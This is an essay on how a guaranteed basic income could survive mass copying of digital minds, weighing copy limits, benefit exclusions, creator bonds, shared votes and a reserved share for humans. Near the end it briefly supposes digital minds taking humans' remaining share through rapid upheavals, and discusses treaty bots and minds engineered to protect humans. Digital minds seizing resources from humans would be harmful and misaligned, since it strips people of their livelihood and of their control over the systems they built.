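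Shulman and Bostrom reach the same result for the whole economy. If people keep making digital minds until a mind earns only what it costs to run, wages will fall towards that cost as natural resources become scarce. Neither humans nor older digital minds that need more hardware to do the same work could live on such a wage. The need for redistribution would then be greatest when workers had no income to spare for taxes.

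With a 50 per cent tax on wages, a copy that receives $20,000 is a net contributor only while it earns more than $40,000. If it receives $100, it remains a net contributor until its wage falls to $200. Payment by need would therefore keep copies net contributors at much lower wages, but not at a wage of $100.

A basic income might itself speed up the fall in wages, because it would make a lower wage acceptable to a copy, as starting wealth does in Hanson's example. Shulman and Bostrom call the claims of such a population "effectively insatiable", because money beyond what the existing copies need can pay for another copy, which then has a claim of its own.

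An economy with low wages can still be rich, though. Hanson expects total wealth to rise while wealth per copy falls, and much of the gain would go to lenders and to the owners of land and hardware, whom the state could tax. While hardware and energy are plentiful, output might grow about as fast as the number of copies. Shulman observes that a country with twice as many people can produce at least twice as much once its capital has grown to match. In that case, the state could keep paying a basic income even after a very large increase in population. This would become harder if land or energy ran short, because each new copy would then add little to output but be owed the same income as the first.

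Assuming a fixed budget therefore probably puts the crisis too early. But revenue would have to grow very fast to keep up with monthly doubling. If the $200 billion doubled every year, a rate no large economy has come near, payment by need would fail after about 19 months instead of 17.

### Free reproduction

Caplan's main reply to Friedman also bears on this argument. In Bet On It, he calls the dictum as silly as the claim that a country cannot have both a welfare state and free reproduction. He grants that welfare gives some people a reason to have children they cannot support, but denies that this justifies draconian limits on the right to have them. In a later post, he adds that one may think free reproduction unwise in a welfare state, but "it's plainly possible." He had already mocked Friedman's argument at Econlib (2014), where the libertarians of an imaginary "Eugenic America" defend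 its breeding laws by quoting one "Milman Friedton".

This is hard to dispute for humans, since many countries have had both for generations. But they can have both because raising a child takes a lot of money and years of a parent's time, even with state help, and most children later work and pay taxes.

Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. If 10,000 people kept up that rate, and every child survived, stayed in the group and did the same, they would number 10 million after four or five generations, which is more than a hundred years. The copies in the example reach that number in ten months. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, makes a similar point in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), saying that the Amish having more children would not matter much to other Americans over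 50 or perhaps even 100 years.

Hanson argues that if children inherit their parents' wish for large families, groups with that wish will eventually make up most of the population. This helps explain why *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) claims that once minds are digital, a state that wants to keep a universal safety net will have to regulate how they reproduce, and do so "in the short run rather than the very long run." A human society could put off that decision for centuries, and economic growth might outpace population growth in the meantime.

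Shulman and Bostrom remove the difference in speed by imagining that humans could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They write that societies would probably then limit how fast people could reproduce, because otherwise a few people who had enormous numbers of children they couldn't support would soon bankrupt any welfare system. At one baby every five minutes, a reactor would produce about 105,000 children a year. If each child were entitled to $10,000 a year, the children produced by 95 reactors in one year would use up the $100 billion left over in the example.

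The difficulty in this case comes from the low cost of making someone who has a full claim on the state. The babies are ordinary humans, so software and doubts about the moral status of machines play no part in it. Caplan is right that a welfare state can survive free reproduction at the present cost of a child, but his argument gives little reason to expect it to survive when another claimant costs $100.

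### How copies differ from migrants

Friedman's "infinite supply" of migrants is at most the population of the rest of the world, because migration only moves people from one place to another. That limit alone would not protect a small country's payments, since 8 billion people sharing $200 billion would get $25 each. But most people have homes, families and work elsewhere and would not give them up for a shrinking payment, so migration would stop before the payment fell that far. In the earlier immigration example, people stopped coming once it had fallen to $6,000.

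Unlike an immigrant, a copy has no earlier life elsewhere to give up. If someone makes copies to collect the equal payment owed to each, making more is profitable until the payment falls to the cost of running a copy. In the example, this happens at about 2 billion minds and $100 each, far below what a human can live on. The supply of hardware limits the number of copies, but people can increase that supply.

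Copying also differs from migration because someone other than the new claimant makes the decision. The Danish and Swiss studies measured how benefits affected migrants' own choice to move, but the original mind, an employer or an owner decides whether to make a copy, based on what they expect to gain. A single owner with enough hardware could create more claimants in a month than a country admits in a year, so the average response to benefits, which matters so much for immigration, might hardly matter for copying.

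The Bet On It reader who defended Friedman also objected to Caplan's comparison of immigrants to babies, because babies are a cross-section of the existing population, whereas migrants select themselves. Copies would instead be chosen by whoever made them. Employers would copy the most productive minds willing to work for little, and people who wanted the payments would copy whichever minds were cheapest to run.

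The payments might also go to the wrong people. According to *Em Redistribution*, a small number of successful humans would have very large families of copies, most of them living near subsistence, while the few copies of other people would usually start out richer. A state that taxed high individual incomes to help those on low ones would then move money from the descendants of less successful humans to those of the most successful.

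## Ways to keep the guarantee solvent, and what each costs

A state that wants to keep paying a guaranteed income can limit how many claimants arrive, limit what newcomers may claim, or charge whoever brings them in. Governments have tried all three on migrants. Each could also work on copies of digital minds, though the burden often falls on someone else.

### Limiting numbers

Border controls protect the budget but harm people who already exist. Caplan's estimate of the gains from moving implies that a low-skilled migrant who is refused a visa loses most of what he could have earned. A limit on copying does this to nobody, because a mind that is never made has no wages to lose.

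Many people conclude that such a limit wrongs no one. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On a strict version of this "person-affecting" view, we have duties only to existing people. We therefore have no duty to create a happy mind, and we have a duty not to create it if its arrival would harm existing people.

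Total utilitarians disagree. They add up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so they value a good new life as much as an equal gain to people already alive. If a copy costs $100 a year and enjoys its life, a limit that prevents a billion copies saves $100 billion a year but gives up a billion good lives. Many who value new lives this way would call a permanent limit an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of the future's potential value.

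Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict person-affecting view gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers replies in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that one can think that creating happy people is neutral without believing that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. The climate example counts only against the second belief, so it does not show that limits on copying wrong anyone. Asymmetric views, on which we have no duty to create good lives but a strong duty to avoid creating bad ones, could even require a limit if unlimited copying would leave most copies in misery.

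An existing mind that wants to copy itself may still have a complaint, because it would lose the freedom to reproduce, which most people consider basic for humans. What would count as reproduction is also unclear, because Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. A mind that moves to a new computer makes a copy too, and Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind can survive such a move. The law would presumably have to allow moves and backups but restrict how many copies run at once.

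To decide whether a restriction is fair, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept it for humans with the same powers. In the baby-reactor case, they expect that societies would ration births by permit or demand money in advance, and they infer that similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. The test helps identify rules that people would impose only on machines. But Shulman and Bostrom mostly predict what human societies would do, and societies have passed unjust laws before. The test also needs an argument that the human rule would be justified, which could be that it protects everyone's subsistence.

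A quota could rise with revenue. If the $200 billion budget in the earlier example grew by 3 per cent, the extra $6 billion would support 60 million more copies without cutting anyone's payment.

Enforcement would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then discard its memory of everything else, though they add that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. If the inspector finds an illegal copy, the state cannot send it home as it could a migrant, because the copy has no earlier home. The state could switch it off, perhaps storing it for later, or leave it running without an income, but either would penalise a mind that had no part in the offence. If the state instead pays to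 support the copy, it rewards whoever broke the rule.

### Limiting what newcomers may claim

The United States restricted immigrants' benefits in the Personal Responsibility and Work Opportunity Reconciliation Act of 1996. According to Brookings' *A growing effort to restrict immigrants' access to public benefits*, Congress wanted to remove "the incentive for illegal immigration", although most unauthorised immigrants were already ineligible for the main programmes. Much of the law concerned people in the country legally.

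*PRWORA's Restrictions on Noncitizen Eligibility for Federal Public Benefits* (Harrington 2020), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the rules on which noncitizens could claim federal benefits. Permanent residents (green card holders) had to wait five years for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and for cash assistance to families, but refugees and people granted asylum did not. To receive Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, a permanent resident generally needed ten years of work. Foreign students, temporary workers and some other legal residents could claim very little, but the law gave everyone access to emergency medical care and allowed exceptions for services such as soup kitchens and short-term shelters.

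Congress went further in 2025 with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which limits immigrants' eligibility for Medicaid and food assistance to permanent residents and a few smaller groups. Refugees must now obtain a green card before they qualify, and they cannot apply for one until they have held refugee status for a year. The Medicaid change took effect on 1 October 2026 and is estimated to have removed hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom work and pay taxes. Fortune's *Trump's Medicaid cuts strip health coverage from some legal immigrants* (2026) describes a family in Arizona who came on a visa for victims of human trafficking. Their son has needed a ventilator since a car accident at 17, and Medicaid had helped cover care that cost almost $25,000 a month. The family is applying for green cards, but his cover would resume only five years after approval. Excluding someone who draws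 so much more than he pays in saves a lot of money, but he may die without the care.

The government has also discouraged claims by people who still qualify. Officials can refuse a green card to anyone likely to become a "public charge", which for most of the law's history meant someone who depended mainly on the state. Under a new rule, they are to consider almost any means-tested benefit. The rule took effect in September 2026 while New York lawmakers were suing to stop it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration's public charge rule for immigrants goes into effect* (2026). The government expects about 1.3 million people to leave or avoid benefit programmes, which would cut payments by $13 billion a year. Brookings points out that the government attributes most of this saving to people whom the public charge test does not cover.

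In 2025 several agencies tried to extend the 1996 exclusions to services such as Head Start, which teaches young children from poor families. Protecting Immigrant Families' *Advocates Applaud Court Order Striking Down Exclusionary Trump Policies* reports that a federal court in Rhode Island has since vacated those policies.

Friedman doubted that a government could deny benefits to immigrants already in the country. The American record supports him only in part. After 1996, Congress restored benefits to some groups, and hospitals continued to treat emergencies, but the main exclusions have lasted thirty years. Denmark also kept its lower benefit rate for newcomers for years at a time, though the effect on arrivals is disputed.

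Friedman also objected that the "blue card", which would admit immigrants without entitling them to welfare, would create two classes of citizens. Caplan answers in Bet On It that Friedman would gladly have stopped licensing barbers even if doctors still needed licences, because he knew that a partial gain in freedom is still a gain. The 2026 article at Econlib compares admission without benefits to a second job offer. John already has an offer that includes health insurance and a pension, and another employer offers him a much higher salary with no benefits. The second offer cannot make him worse off, because he can turn it down.

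This argument is persuasive when a migrant has just arrived, but less so if she falls ill after working and paying taxes alongside her neighbours for twenty years. The Econlib article itself concedes that unequal access would be unfair to her.

A copy never gets John's choice, because someone else decides to make it. If its life is worth living, one could still say that being created has not harmed it. But Bostrom and Shulman think even real consent is not always enough, because an unusually compliant mind could agree to poor conditions and then copy itself until its copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass".

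Waiting periods might also be much harsher for copies. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human would experience a five-year wait as 5,000 years. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase outdated minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. Many copies might therefore die before they qualified, which would save the state money.

### Priority for humans

Permanently excluding digital minds would require a reason to treat them differently from humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles that limit which reasons could count. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so a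 mind would not have lower moral status because it was copied.

The principles apply only to beings with equal function and experience. A faithful emulation of a human brain might qualify, but many other digital minds would not. Mathers adds that someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the substrate principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. Both principles also allow payment by need, since Bostrom and Shulman accept that beings of equal status may deserve unequal treatment when their interests differ. But a state could not refuse a copy the $100 it needs on the ground that copies matter less.

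Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways to defend a larger privilege for humans. One is to appeal to contractarian theories, which base justice on what parties would agree to. Some of these theories give a larger share to those with more bargaining power. They would favour humans while humans are much stronger than digital minds, but would favour digital minds if those became stronger, just when humans most needed protection. Shulman and Bostrom also say that the contractarian approach comes "perilously close" to the idea that might makes right.

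A community might instead claim a right to favour its own members over equally deserving outsiders, as states already do with welfare. But people have used similar claims to justify oppressing many human groups and abusing animals. Shulman and Bostrom want anyone who relies on loyalty to humans to ask first whether it would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

Appealing to social ties might avoid that comparison, since we seem to owe more to people who are part of our lives than to distant strangers. But this would not separate humans from machines, because a digital assistant or factory worker could have closer ties to us than a human on the other side of the world. The argument would work better against a billion copies that someone made last month and nobody knows, and those are the copies that threaten the budget.

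### Charging the sponsor or creator

In 2002 Denmark began to require a deposit from residents bringing in a foreign spouse. According to Adema's comment on Agersnap and colleagues, the deposit was 7,500 euros, and sponsors also had to show that they had adequate housing and had not recently received social assistance. The sum almost doubled in 2018. In July 2024 the government cut it from about 114,000 kroner to 57,000, according to the Danish Immigration Service (2024). The 2026 figure is 61,709 kroner, or about 8,300 euros, according to New to Denmark's *The collateral guarantee*. The spouse can reduce it by 40 per cent by passing Danish tests. The sponsor normally gets the rest back after ten years, or earlier if the spouse becomes a permanent resident, but a divorce does not release it.

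If the spouse needs certain benefits, the municipality can take the cost from the deposit, but this rarely happens. The Local (2021) reports on a survey of Denmark's ten largest municipalities by Marriage without Borders, a group that opposes the scheme. Between 2015 and 2017, only about one in 300 of these spouses received benefits that led a municipality to draw on the money. For each guarantee, the municipalities recovered 126 kroner a year on average and spent 470 kroner on administration. Copenhagen drew nothing in 2020 and spent 1.3 million kroner running the scheme.

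Mattias Tesfaye, the immigration minister at the time, said the deposit had a "clear preventative effect". That could be true, since a deposit that deters claims would seldom pay out. But spouses who claim benefits also risk losing their right to stay, which may deter them even without a deposit, and people with no savings cannot sponsor anyone. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations. A Danish woman engaged to a Yemeni man told The Local that the rule divides Danes into "A" and "B" teams by wealth.

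Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar charge for people who could reproduce very quickly: before creating offspring, they might have to post a bond large enough to meet the offspring's needs. For a digital mind that does not age, the money might have to last indefinitely. If the mind costs c a year and the bond earns interest at a rate r, the bond must be

c / r

If whoever makes a copy must post a bond whose interest covers the copy's yearly support, each new copy brings as much into the shared fund as it draws. At 3 per cent interest, a copy that needs $100 a year requires a bond of $3,333, so someone who wanted a million copies would have to set aside $3.3 billion. The bond for each copy would be $200,000 if hardware brought the yearly cost to $6,000, and about $667,000 if the state promised every mind an equal $20,000 a year. A copy that made further copies would have to post new bonds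 for them.

The Danish deposit is much too small to support a person for life, but it is enough for Denmark because most spouses never claim support. A state might likewise accept smaller bonds while copies earned good wages. But if copying drove wages down to running costs, a great many copies might need help at once, and a fund meant for occasional unemployment would soon run out.

How secure the guarantee is depends on who holds the money. In 1996 Congress complained that earlier promises by immigrants' sponsors had been "unenforceable", as Harrington records. A creator's promise would be just as useless if the creator went bankrupt. A bond held in a separate account would survive the bankruptcy, as long as other creditors could not seize it. If a bank or insurer only guaranteed the money, the state would still depend on that firm, which might fail in the same slump that left the copies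 without work.

A creator abroad is harder to charge. The state could demand a bond when a copy arrived or first claimed support, but a creator who had sent a thousand copies over a network might refuse to pay. The state would then have to support the copies or turn them away, the same choice it faces with immigrants.

Denmark returns the deposit if the spouse's permit has lapsed and the spouse has died or left the country, once any benefits are repaid. A similar rule for copies would give a creator a reason to delete a copy, because he would get $3,333 back when it ceased to exist. The state could instead keep the balance in a common fund.

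With a bond, still only the rich could afford to reproduce. But a bond is easier to defend than the Danish deposit, because the deposit can keep two existing people apart. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that whoever creates a digital mind has a duty to consider its welfare, and this gives the creator a stronger reason to pay than other taxpayers have.

### Votes for copies

None of these rules would last if copies could vote to repeal them. In the example, copies outnumber the 10 million humans after ten months. With one vote each, they could raise their own payments, abolish the bonds or change the law of property. A rich creator might also make minds that reliably supported his party. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce such minds, a democracy must either regulate their creation or modify one person, one vote.

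Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share his voting power with his copies. If he made 99 copies, each of the 100 would have a hundredth of a vote. The 10,000 digital minds at the start of the example would then share 10,000 votes with all their copies, or about 0.1 per cent of the total. Nobody could gain votes by copying, but each creator would lose some of his own influence.

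A billion minds would eventually share those 10,000 votes, so one human would have as much say as 100,000 of them. Sharing a vote may look fair while new copies still think much as the original voter does, but after twenty years of different work and friendships, they might disagree about most things and still have one vote between them. Human parents keep their full vote when a child turns eighteen. It is also unclear how the proposal would apply to a new kind of mind designed by a company, since a company has no vote to share.

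### A reserved share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise over all resources, of which the budget for basic income is only a part. They compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get everything.
- **B:** digital "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do, get everything.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

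A total utilitarian would prefer B but consider C about 99.99 per cent as good. Shulman and Bostrom think C may also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as A, because an economy of digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than ours. People who do not know which side will win, or which moral theory is right, therefore have good reason to agree on C.

Mathers objects that the figure of 90 per cent lacks an argument. Presumably the idea is that extra wealth does little for people who already live very well. But Mathers notes Bostrom's earlier suggestion that future humans might find expensive new ways to reach much higher well-being. If so, humans could be much worse off with a ten-thousandth of the wealth than with all of it.

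The split would also be disastrous if it came too early. In the example, 0.01 per cent of $200 billion is $20 million, or $2 a year for each human. The total would have to reach $1,000 trillion for their share to cover the $100 billion they need to live. In their later *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman say one could plausibly argue for giving existing humanity a much larger share, such as 10 per cent, though they consider that case weaker than the one for smaller minimums.

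Even a good bargain might not hold. Once the digital minds exist, a strict utilitarian among them would want to take the last 0.01 per cent too. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that political upheavals might come at digital speed. A society that has one revolution a century would have one about every five weeks if it ran a thousand times faster, and humans would have to keep their property through all of them.

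One suggestion is that "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently, could help. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together, but the less skilled party might miss a hidden flaw. Alternatively, the less skilled party, probably humans, could design the bot and the other could inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled party is able to build one.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating, as a safeguard, a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to protect humans. They compare this to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think the minds' own approval of the arrangement would strengthen the case for it.

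Shulman and Bostrom recognise that the method may be wrong even if the result is good. Parents teach children to respect their elders, but many people would object if parents engineered that respect into a child's genes. They see two differences with digital minds. A programmer has to give a new mind some set of preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. And an engineered child might suffer if the implanted wish conflicted with her other desires, whereas a programmer might be able to design a digital mind without such a conflict.

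The argument about defaults does not cover a copy of a human brain, because the copy already has the original's preferences. For other minds, the argument shows that someone must choose their preferences, but not that humans may choose whatever benefits humans. The minds' approval is also weak evidence that the arrangement is fair, because their designers would have built in that approval. Bostrom and Shulman themselves say that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard, and that we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created.
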